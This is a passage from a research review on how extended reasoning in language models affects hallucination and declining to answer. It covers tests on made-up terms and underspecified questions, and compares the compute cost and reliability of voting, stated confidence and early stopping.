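| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 62% | 26% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 77% | 95% | 3% | 30% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 49% | 92% | 3% | 33% | 91% |

Reasoning made the answers of the two GPT-5 models much more reliable. For the other four models, selective risk moved by about five points at most, but reasoning changed how often they answered. Gemini and Claude answered more questions and gave more wrong answers, while the Qwen models answered fewer and gave fewer wrong ones. On FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts, reasoning raised the accuracy of all six.

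Reasoning for longer helped much less. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. From low to high effort, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. At high effort, GPT-5 gave about as many wrong answers as it did with almost no reasoning, but about twice as many right ones. Its selective risk at high effort works out to roughly 35%, compared with 26% at low effort and 55% with almost no reasoning.

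Wrong answers fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, while several other models showed no clear trend.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of these changes to the model's willingness to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini answered wrongly at low effort but not at high effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered the rest correctly.

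These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model at low effort gets 5 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 65. Only the 5 right answers and the 65 declined questions can become new errors. If longer reasoning turned both into wrong answers at the same rate, about 93% of new errors would still come from declined questions. The totals are better evidence because every question ends up right, wrong or declined. If accuracy stays flat and wrong answers increase, the model must be declining less.

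The chains suggest how this happens. In one example, at low effort, gpt-oss-20b declined to say when a researcher received an honor. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended up fairly confident in 2005, the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes.

They also report that the wrong answer first appears relatively earlier in longer chains, on average 17% of the way through at high effort and 46% at low effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens. The percentage was lower at high effort because the model wrote far more text after the wrong answer, not because it produced the wrong answer sooner. It also repeated that answer more often.

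Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning when its budget was 256 tokens, and then it declined to answer. It gave more wrong answers with 512 tokens because it could finish reasoning, and sometimes reached a wrong answer. Some of the apparent caution from short reasoning may therefore come from the token limit rather than the model's judgment.

### Why more computation cannot supply a missing fact

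Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why accuracy should level off. They consider facts that nothing else implies, such as a person's birthday, where each of m possible answers is equally likely beforehand. A chain is text that the trained model generates, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the model already holds. If I is that information, then for any method of using the model

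chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

For a birthday, m is 365. If training left no trace of the date, I is zero and the model must fail to give the right answer at least 88% of the time. This limit is loose, since a model that can only guess would actually fail 99.7% of the time. Declining counts as a failure here, so the formula limits accuracy but doesn't determine whether the model declines or guesses.

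The limit applies to voting as much as to long chains, because a vote only combines more text from the same model. It doesn't apply if the model can look things up. On 200 hard questions that require search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41% to 53% as it reasoned longer, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 17% to 8%. Without the search tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

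### Terms that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and names. A program built them from pieces of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. The questions ask whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Any response that supplies a meaning, date or place counts as an error.

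These questions have a false premise, so they have no right answer. But models respond to made-up terms much as they do to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set, the rate of declining to answer questions about made-up terms correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare terms and 0.31 with the rate for common ones. The results are therefore also relevant to facts that a model has barely seen.

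The table gives error rates on about a thousand made-up technical terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
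| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models do worse. Their evidence about reasoning itself is weak, because they did not compare any reasoning model with a non-reasoning version of the same model, and Gemma-3-12B, an ordinary chat model, did worst of all. Newer models are not always safer either. Gemini 3.6 Flash made more errors than 3.5 Flash on seven of eight combinations of question type and set.

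More reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b here, which seems to contradict the 25-point rise in its wrong answers on SimpleQA. Differences between the tests could explain this. Zhao and colleagues compared low effort with high, while Jung and Gonen compared low with medium. Jung and Gonen also counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium effort many chains ran past the length limit. If those chains were the most likely to be wrong, leaving them out would make medium effort look better than it is. The result casts doubt on the idea that errors rise steadily with effort, but it comes from one model at two settings.

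### Questions nobody could answer as posed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models do poorly on questions with a missing premise. Such questions are a fairer test of reasoning than questions about obscure facts, since careful reading is enough to see that they have no answer.

Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets, and some of the questions leave out necessary information. The team made mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How many apples does she have left?" Pan and colleagues later tested TIAR on this benchmark.

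AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning models declined fewer of the questions they should have, with an average drop of 24%. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. When a question left out necessary information, they often invented it.

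When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its rate of declining to answer stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. R1-Distill showed the same trend, while results for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were mixed.

Two pairs of models are a small sample, and both date from early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Olmo and Phi models. The test used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which contains grade-school problems with one quantity removed from each. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to decline if it was.

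The ordinary models declined unanswerable questions more accurately than they answered answerable ones, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. Their statistical test supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it compares the gap between answering and declining, which would widen even if reasoning training improved the answers and did not affect declining. Still, every reasoning model declined less accurately than it answered, despite the warning in the prompt.

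Results on questions about videos are more mixed. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses matched pairs of simulated physical scenes. In one pair, the first video shows a ball's final position, and in the second a wall hides it. Other videos stop before a tumbling die settles, and some questions ask about an object that isn't there. A good model answers the first version of each pair and declines the second.

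The prompt did not mention declining. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct declining by 4 to 13 percentage points on each of four question sets, but lowered Qwen3-VL's by 1 to 14 points. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a larger reasoning budget raised the rate on two sets and lowered it on two, all by less than 5 points. GPT-5 rarely declined, though it did so slightly more often at high effort than at medium. Pramono and colleagues think the effect depends on how a developer trained the model to reason, which would also fit the differences among the text models.

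An instruction in the prompt mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of the unanswerable versions, compared with 30% without the instruction. The share of answerable questions it wrongly declined rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%.

### Doubts that never reach the answer

A reasoning model's chain often indicates that a question has no answer, but the final response answers it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues normally gave their judge only the final response. When they included the chain, the judge found more expressions of doubt, which the final answers had dropped. But it also found doubt on more answerable questions, particularly with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Doubt in a chain is therefore a poor signal on its own for when a model should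 decline to answer.

*AbstentionOPSD* measures this more strictly. A judge first read only the question and the chain, and recorded whether the chain explicitly identified missing or inconsistent information. It then checked the final answer. Qwen3-4B's chains identified such a flaw in nearly four fifths of 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. These cases make up about 34% of all the unanswerable questions. The model failed on 53% in total, so most of its failures came after the chain had identified the flaw.

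One of the problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and says that the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but doesn't give the initial rate. The paper's ten training updates used only this problem. They cut the share of overridden diagnoses from 42.7% to 4.5%, but also lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%. A simple classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions from the model's internal state with an AUROC of about 0.96 both before and after training, so training seems to have changed how the model used this information rather than whether it had it.

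*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar behavior in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on competition problems altered to have no solution. Some chains failed by inventing what was missing and producing an answer. Others kept repeating the same reasoning until they hit a limit of 10,000 tokens, often after noting that the problem could not be solved.

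The researchers then interrupted the failed chains at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the circular chains, the model declined at least once. When asked instead to explain why the problem had no solution, the models often did so correctly.

Liu and colleagues also tested existing methods for ending chains early. Dynasor-CoT, for example, repeatedly asks for an answer partway through a chain and stops once successive answers agree. It raised the rate of declining for all five models:

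| Model | Declined, full chains | Declined, stopped early | Accuracy on answerable problems, full chains | Accuracy, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 36% | 62% | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 56% | 70% | 63% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 51% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 66% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 66% | 67% | 63% |

This is some of the best evidence that length itself does harm, because the model and the question stay the same. But part of the gain from early stopping probably comes from circular chains, which would otherwise reach the limit and count as failures to decline, even though they contain no confident wrong answer.

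### Is length the cause?

Other experiments suggest that how a model learned to use a long chain matters more than the chain's length. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that on unanswerable questions, reasoning models mention missing information within about the first quarter of their chains, and the rest adds little. By contrast, 83 people in a small study took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

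To discourage the extra text, the team designed a reward called SURE for use with GRPO:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 if the model correctly answers or correctly declines, and 0 otherwise. The chain has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then declines. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375, or 0.63. If it had stopped after sentence 12, its reward would have been 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but this does not seem to have happened.

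The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. SURE raised the rate at which models correctly declined by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or by 14.7% according to the abstract, and shortened the chains by 44%. But a reward for accuracy alone also raised the rate of declining, and it only shortened chains on unanswerable questions from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. A model can therefore learn to decline while writing nearly as much, so length can't be the whole problem.

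The training questions are a more likely cause. About 60% of those used with SURE were unanswerable, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems with known answers and never rewards declining. Kirichenko and colleagues found supporting evidence in Tülu 3, a family of models with a copy released after each stage of training. The models declined less often after the stage that used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. As a control, *AbstentionOPSD* restored the missing payphone rate and trained on the now answerable problem in the same way, and the model did not learn to decline.

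### What happens to agreement

When a model does not know a fact, sampling more chains reduces wrong answers better than lengthening one. Zhao and colleagues took majority votes over up to 15 chains for five of the models they tested, on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, and all five gave fewer wrong answers. For GPT-5 mini, going from one chain to 15 reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points, whereas making a single chain 11 times as long raised them by more than 15 points on SimpleQA.

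Like longer chains, voting avoided wrong answers mostly by declining. When a single chain gave a wrong answer on SimpleQA and the vote did not, the vote declined in 74% of cases for GPT-5 mini and 97% for Qwen3-8B. The untrained Llama model in Wei and colleagues' tests behaved similarly. The vote used no agreement threshold, so a system that required 75% agreement would presumably have declined more often.

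On questions with a missing premise, the vote depends on what each chain assumes in its place. In the payphone problem, an assumed initial rate of 25 cents gives $8.00, 30 cents gives $8.80, and 20 cents throughout gives $7.20. If ten chains use different rates, agreement is low and the system declines to answer, even if the missing rate isn't mentioned in any of them.

But some missing details have an obvious default. If a question about a 180-mile trip gives no speed, all the chains might assume 60 miles an hour and agree. Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models tend to fill gaps with typical values, for instance by estimating how many students a campus commonly has. This would make the chains more likely to reach the same answer.

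Unanimous errors on benchmarks could also come from memorization. Many unanswerable test problems are well-known problems with a sentence removed, and a model that saw the original in training might fill in the missing number in every chain. Agreement would then look like a less reliable signal on the benchmark than it would be on a user's own incomplete question.

How often invented answers agree should also depend on the kind of question. When models are asked about a made-up term, the dates they invent will probably differ between chains, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Invented meanings may agree more often, because every chain can derive much the same meaning from the parts of the term. These predictions remain untested, since none of the studies described here sampled several full chains on unanswerable questions and measured how often the invented answers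 matched.

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. "Answer entropy" separated right from wrong "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.899 for the ordinary version and 0.492, no better than guessing, for the reasoning version. This entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens while it writes the answer. It comes from a single chain in which the model always takes the most likely token, so it does not measure agreement among chains.

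The result is consistent with Bahuguna's finding on GPQA that a finished chain almost completely determines the answer, so uncertainty is visible only when several chains are compared. Singal considers sampling the most useful remaining experiment. The collapse did not occur in every reasoning model, since GLM-4.1V-9B had an AUROC of 0.716.

### Checking the question instead of the answer

If all the chains contain the same invented premise, it is still visible in their text. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called Trace Inversion. The model writes a chain, then reconstructs, from the chain alone, the question it seems to answer. Three checks compare this question with the original, and the system declines if at least two find a mismatch. For the 180-mile trip, the reconstructed question would include a speed of 60 miles an hour,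 which the user never gave.

The team tested four models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b, on nine datasets, three of which mix answerable and unanswerable questions. They counted correct abstention decisions the same way as Soudani and colleagues. Trace Inversion made the correct decision 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 52% to 65% for the best of five other methods.

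The other methods use token probabilities, stated confidence, the model's review of its own answer, and two ways of having models challenge or advise one another. None of the five measures agreement among sampled chains, so the experiment does not show whether Trace Inversion beats a method that does. All five did worse, by about two percentage points on average, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also scored 13 to 20 points lower on the datasets with unanswerable questions than on the others, while Trace Inversion's gaps were 3 to 7 points.

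Trace Inversion may therefore suit the cases where agreement is most likely to fail. It would do little to catch a false belief about an obscure fact, because a chain can answer the user's exact question and still be wrong. A system could combine Trace Inversion with agreement by declining if the sampled answers vary widely or if the reconstructed question contains something the user did not supply. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test that combination.

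## Are several chains worth their cost?

On obscure factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that voting over several chains reduced wrong answers, while letting one chain run longer often increased them. But each extra chain from a reasoning model can take thousands of tokens, so anyone who deploys these models needs to know whether a signal that takes less compute would lead to the same decisions to answer or decline.

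### Four signals and their prices

The table shows how many tokens four signals use in an illustrative case where a full chain takes 8,000 tokens, a final answer takes 20, and each sampling method draws eight samples.

| Signal | Tokens written | What can differ between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among eight full chains | 64,000 | The reasoning and the answer |
| Agreement among eight short answers without reasoning | 160 | The answer the model gives at once |
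| Agreement among eight final answers drawn after one fixed chain | about 8,160 | Only the last few tokens |
| One chain with a stated confidence | about 8,000 | Nothing, since there is one sample |

These counts leave out the prompt. They also measure computation rather than waiting time. Eight chains can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest.

Agreement among eight short answers indicates the model's confidence before it reasons. This signal takes little compute and can be good. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among immediate answers was close to calibrated for base models. But it describes the immediate answer, which a reasoning model often replaces. If a problem takes several steps, the short answers may disagree even though every full chain would get it right. Short answers seem better suited to simple facts, which need little reasoning.

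Generating one chain and redrawing only its final answer takes far more compute than eight short answers and probably reveals very little. The model has usually committed to an answer by the end of a chain, and the chain's text nearly determines the next few tokens. Bahuguna measured typical odds of more than 700 million to one for the answer letter. At those odds, eight redraws would disagree only about once in 90 million questions, so agreement would be 1 for right and wrong answers alike.

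Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, found a related pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared each 30-word stretch of a chain with the possible answers using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that similar passages lie close together. On GPQA Diamond, the stretch just before the end tended to lie closer to the correct option, but this relation reversed in the last stretch. They conclude that the closing words reflect the option the model is about to choose, whether or not it is correct.

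Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, came closer to a direct test. They stopped chains at many points and asked for the answer twice, wording the request differently each time. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, but only 16% of the time in the final third. No published study appears to have measured how well agreement between redrawn answers separates right answers from wrong ones.

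### Stated confidence against agreement

That leaves stated confidence as the main alternative to full chains. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The 17 tasks were GSM8K, AIME, GPQA Diamond and the 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro.

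For each question, they drew ten chains, each ending in an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They then repeatedly picked a few of the ten to see how well each signal worked with that many chains. With several chains, their stated-confidence score is the average confidence of the chains that reached the majority answer. A combined score is the unweighted average of this score and agreement.

Suppose two chains both answer 42, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. Agreement is 1, the average stated confidence is 0.8, and the combined score is 0.9. If the second chain had answered 36 instead, agreement would be 0.5. A random draw would settle the tie, and the combined score would be 0.7 if 42 won and 0.6 if 36 did.

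The table gives the average AUROC over the three models. STEM here means science, engineering and related subjects without mathematics.

| Signal | Chains | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
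| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two chains with both signals did better than eight chains with either signal alone in all three groups of subjects. In the illustrative case, two chains use 16,000 tokens and eight use 64,000. Going from two chains to eight raised the combined score's AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 in the other two groups.

The combination works well partly because agreement between two chains can take only two values, 0.5 and 1. Agreement alone therefore ranks every question on which the chains agree as equally safe, and stated confidence can separate those questions. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals ranked questions least alike when there were few chains, and less alike in mathematics, where combining them helped most, than in other subjects. The exact weighting of the two signals made little difference.

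In mathematics, agreement over eight chains scores 0.794, against 0.713 for one stated confidence, but almost all of that lead comes from AIME. The average gives AIME's 60 problems the same weight as each of the other two sets, which have more than 1,300 problems each. Without AIME, the figures are 0.742 and 0.737, so eight chains give almost no advantage. Combining agreement with stated confidence over two chains still reaches 0.816.

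AIME and law are the main exceptions to the general pattern. On AIME, agreement between two chains had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.664 for one chain's stated confidence. The margins of error are wide, and Del and colleagues report that a simpler request for confidence worked much better on AIME. In law, one chain's stated confidence was barely better than guessing (0.574), and averaging over eight chains raised it only to 0.594. Agreement over eight chains reached 0.668, higher than the two signals combined over two chains (0.654). With eight chains each, agreement was also slightly ahead of stated confidence in physics and engineering, but it trailed on the other 13 tasks.

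Del and colleagues also had the model reread its chain and rate it. Overall, this worked no better than asking it to state its confidence along with its answer, and it worked worst when the model judged the chain by its hedging language. Using the tokens to sample a second full chain worked better.

### Short reasoning at the same price

A system could also spend its tokens on many short chains instead of a few long ones. Del and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same number of tokens, agreement was markedly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones with long reasoning than with short reasoning. Stated confidence remained a strong signal with long reasoning.

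Part of the explanation is that the same budget allows more short chains, and a larger sample gives a finer measure of agreement. Long reasoning may also hide disagreement. A long chain can try several answers and discard all but one, so answers that would have appeared as different votes are not counted. This fits Althoubi's finding that agreement had a slightly lower AUROC with reasoning on.

A model at low effort can have an excellent signal for when to decline and still decline most hard problems, because it cannot solve them. The result is therefore not a reason for users to switch to short reasoning.

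### How far stated confidence can be trusted

Whether stated confidence is worth using depends on the model. It did worse than agreement in Ding's test of GPT-4.1 mini, and Kumaran found that it predicts a model's commitment better than its correctness. Like agreement, it needs checking before anyone treats it as a probability.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on medical questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Combining three kinds of information from four chains gave a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for agreement over eight chains. The combined signal scored higher for both models on all three question sets.

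The three kinds of information are geometry, coverage and stated confidence. Geometry is the distance between the chain's text and the possible answers, and a count of the votes. Coverage records whether a judge model finds the correct answer among candidates that another model proposes. As Boubnovski Martell and colleagues describe it, computing coverage seems to require the reference answer, which a deployed system would not have. The lead of 0.07 may therefore overstate what a user would gain.

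Their other comparison avoids this problem by keeping the answer that won the vote and scoring it by distance instead of by its share of the votes. Over 18 settings, which added Llama 3.3 70B as a third model, the median AUROC rose by 0.060. So the text of a few chains does seem to contain information that a vote count leaves out.

Adding stated confidence to coverage and geometry helped in only six of the 18 settings. This is a harder test than Del and colleagues', because geometry already includes the votes and coverage may include the answer. Used alone, stated confidence scored from 0.53 for Llama on MMLU-Pro to 0.76 for Claude on the medical questions, so a developer would have to test it on their own model and type of question.

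### Stopping once the chains agree

Each additional chain improves accuracy by less. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, but this took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. The set has 30 problems, so each additional problem solved took roughly 24 million tokens.

Deciding whether to decline rarely takes hundreds of chains, and the system can often stop before drawing all the chains it planned. For example, if it answers only when at least six of eight chains agree, it can stop early without changing any decision. It can answer as soon as one answer has six votes, and decline as soon as three chains have differed from the leading answer, because no answer can then reach six. A question on which all chains agree takes six chains, and one on which they all differ takes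 four.

Stopping even earlier saves more chains but changes some of the system's decisions. If the system also answers whenever the first three chains agree, easy questions take three chains instead of six. But a wrong answer that the model gives 40% of the time gets six of eight votes in about 5% of batches, and with the shortcut the system accepts it in about 9%. Each extra stopping point gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted, so the threshold has to be set using held-out questions run with the same stopping rule.

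### Deciding from one finished chain

Stopping early still requires several chains on every question. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that generates one full chain and uses it to decide whether to sample more. After each sentence of the chain, the system records how the model's probability is spread over the answer options, how uncertain the model was about the words it wrote, and features of the text such as hedging words. A small neural network uses this sequence of records to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it samples up to ten chains and stops once they agree.

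The network was trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, then tested on MedQA and three other multiple-choice sets with only the threshold adjusted. With gpt-oss-20b, the method used 72% fewer tokens than always voting over ten chains and 37% fewer than stopping once chains agreed. Its accuracy was lower by 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points respectively, within the margin of error. These figures imply that stopping once chains agreed used roughly half as many tokens as full voting.

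The system has no tally for questions it accepts after one chain. Users who want to set their own thresholds for declining have to rely on the network's estimate for those questions, and Xiong and colleagues did not test the estimate for that purpose. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and a separately trained network for each language model. It saved less with smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose right and wrong chains looked more alike.

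### Pruning chains

Another way to save computation is to end unpromising chains early. Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, begins with 16 complete chains per question. It measures the model's confidence at each token by how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few candidates, and averages this over stretches of about 2,000 tokens. A chain's score is its lowest average. The stricter version sets a cut-off that only the top tenth of the first 16 chains would pass, and ends any later chain that falls below it. Sampling stops when one answer holds at least 95% of the confidence-weighted vote, or after 512 chains.

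The table compares this version with an ordinary vote over 512 chains on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, full vote | Accuracy, DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-8B | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| HMMT 2025 | DeepSeek-8B | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
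| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 63.4% | 64.5% | 44% |
| HMMT 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

The gains come from discarding chains. When Fu and colleagues kept every chain and only weighted the votes by average confidence, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points across 14 comparisons. Althoubi's attempts at confidence weighting also failed. Discarding chains lowers accuracy when the model is confidently wrong. On a Brown University competition, one version that kept only the most confident tenth of gpt-oss-120b's finished chains reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 82.9%.

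These experiments measured accuracy, but pruning could harm decisions about when to decline more than it harms accuracy. If pruning removes the four dissenting chains and one of the 42s from the ten-chain example, agreement rises from 0.6 to 1, and a system with a threshold of 0.75 answers instead of declining. Even if the removed chains were poor, their disagreement was a reason to decline. DeepConf also returns its leading answer when it runs out of budget without reaching 95%. A system designed to decline could say "I don't know" at that point, although Fu and colleagues did not test this.

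Sultan and Astudillo (2026), in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, prune less aggressively. They run all the chains in parallel and periodically discard all but a subset that has high confidence and covers a wide range of the words in the whole set. This cut token use by 10% to 35% in many tests on three mathematics benchmarks. Keeping varied chains might preserve more of the disagreement than keeping only confident ones, but Sultan and Astudillo aimed to make voting more efficient and did not test declining to answer.

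### Why agreement inside one chain fails

Looking for agreement inside a single chain takes less compute than sampling several, but the idea failed in its most thorough test, which Mo and colleagues published in September 2026. Dynasor-CoT, for example, uses this kind of agreement when it stops a chain once successive interim answers match.

They generated complete chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, then asked for an answer at many points along each one. This let them replay any stopping rule and compare its answer with the chain's final answer. They tried 3,520 rules, which varied how many recent answers had to match, what share of them had to, and how often the program asked for an answer. Before the test, they registered three standards. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy and required at least 10% fewer tokens. The loosest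 allowed a loss of 3.5 points and required at least 30% fewer tokens.

No rule met any of the standards. Only 40 rules stayed within the one-point loss limit, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens. In a separate measurement on MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answer was right 50.5% of the time at the point where three successive answers first matched without hedging, and 90.7% of the time at the end of the chain. On one problem, the model gave 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

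Interrupting a chain forces the model to produce an answer even if it hasn't reached one. Early on, it may produce a placeholder and repeat it until the reasoning gets further, which is why changing the wording so often changed the answer near the start. Two people labeled 134 cases in which the rule had stopped on a wrong answer. In 57% of them, the model had not yet settled on any answer, and in 25% it had settled on a wrong one. In the rest, the wrong answer came from the format of the request.

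Requiring longer agreement did not solve the problem. A rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of tokens, but 10.6% of its stops fixed an answer that later changed in the full chain. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting itself, and only 16 kept a correct answer that it would have changed to a wrong one. Requiring 24 matching answers reduced the share of such stops to 7%, but the rule then stopped so late that it saved only 13% of tokens.

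Answers taken at different points in one chain share nearly all their reasoning, unlike answers from separate chains, so they tend to be wrong together. Their agreement shows that the answer has not changed recently, but the reasoning may still be unfinished.

DEER, an earlier method, met all three standards using a signal other than agreement. It waits for natural breaks in the reasoning, asks for a trial answer, and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. At one setting, it saved 28% of tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Mo and colleagues then varied the timing and the signal separately. Within the one-point limit on lost accuracy, checking agreement at DEER's breaks saved at most 3.9% of tokens, while checking DEER's probability at the original intervals saved 13.9%. Both the signal and the timing mattered, but only changing the signal reduced the loss of accuracy.

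The negative result applies to agreement used alone. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* describes a method that checks for agreement only after successive reasoning steps have become redundant, and Mo and colleagues report that it removes about a quarter of the tokens without losing accuracy. The loss of accuracy also depends on the settings. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Dynasor-CoT lowered accuracy on answerable problems by only 1 to 7 points, while a closely related stopping method lost 56 to 70 points at its default settings in Mo and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues' improvements in declining to answer came from unanswerable problems, where a longer chain cannot reach a correct answer.

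### Quitting mid-chain

If a system is going to decline, doing so early avoids generating the rest of the chain. When Davidov and colleagues' network predicted failure, it did so on average within the first half of the response.

Letting the model reason for a while before deciding whether to decline a question uses tokens but improves the choice of which questions to decline. With one in ten questions declined, the method saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a similar network that decided before the model wrote anything. With nine in ten declined, it saved 92% to 95% as many. At that higher rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 91% of the OlympiadBench questions it answered right, compared with 75% for the best method that decided at a fixed point and 43% when it answered every question.

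Some unpromising chains would have recovered if the model had not quit. On GSM8K, where Qwen was right 88% of the time, declining one question in ten raised accuracy on the rest to 92%, which implies it would have answered roughly half of the declined questions correctly. The two models in the study write fairly short solutions. A reasoning model that writes long chains and often backtracks may have more chances to quit too soon.

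Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, try to detect unanswerable questions using only the chain's visible text. They compared chains on ordinary GSM8K problems with chains on the same problems with information removed, and compiled 102 phrases that mark a missing premise, such as "impossible to determine". A program checks the chain every 250 tokens and stops it if these phrases appear more frequently than they normally do on answerable questions.

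One version of the test works as follows. Let μ be the average gap in tokens between phrases on answerable questions and σ the standard deviation of the gaps. If N phrases have appeared after t tokens, the program computes

z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

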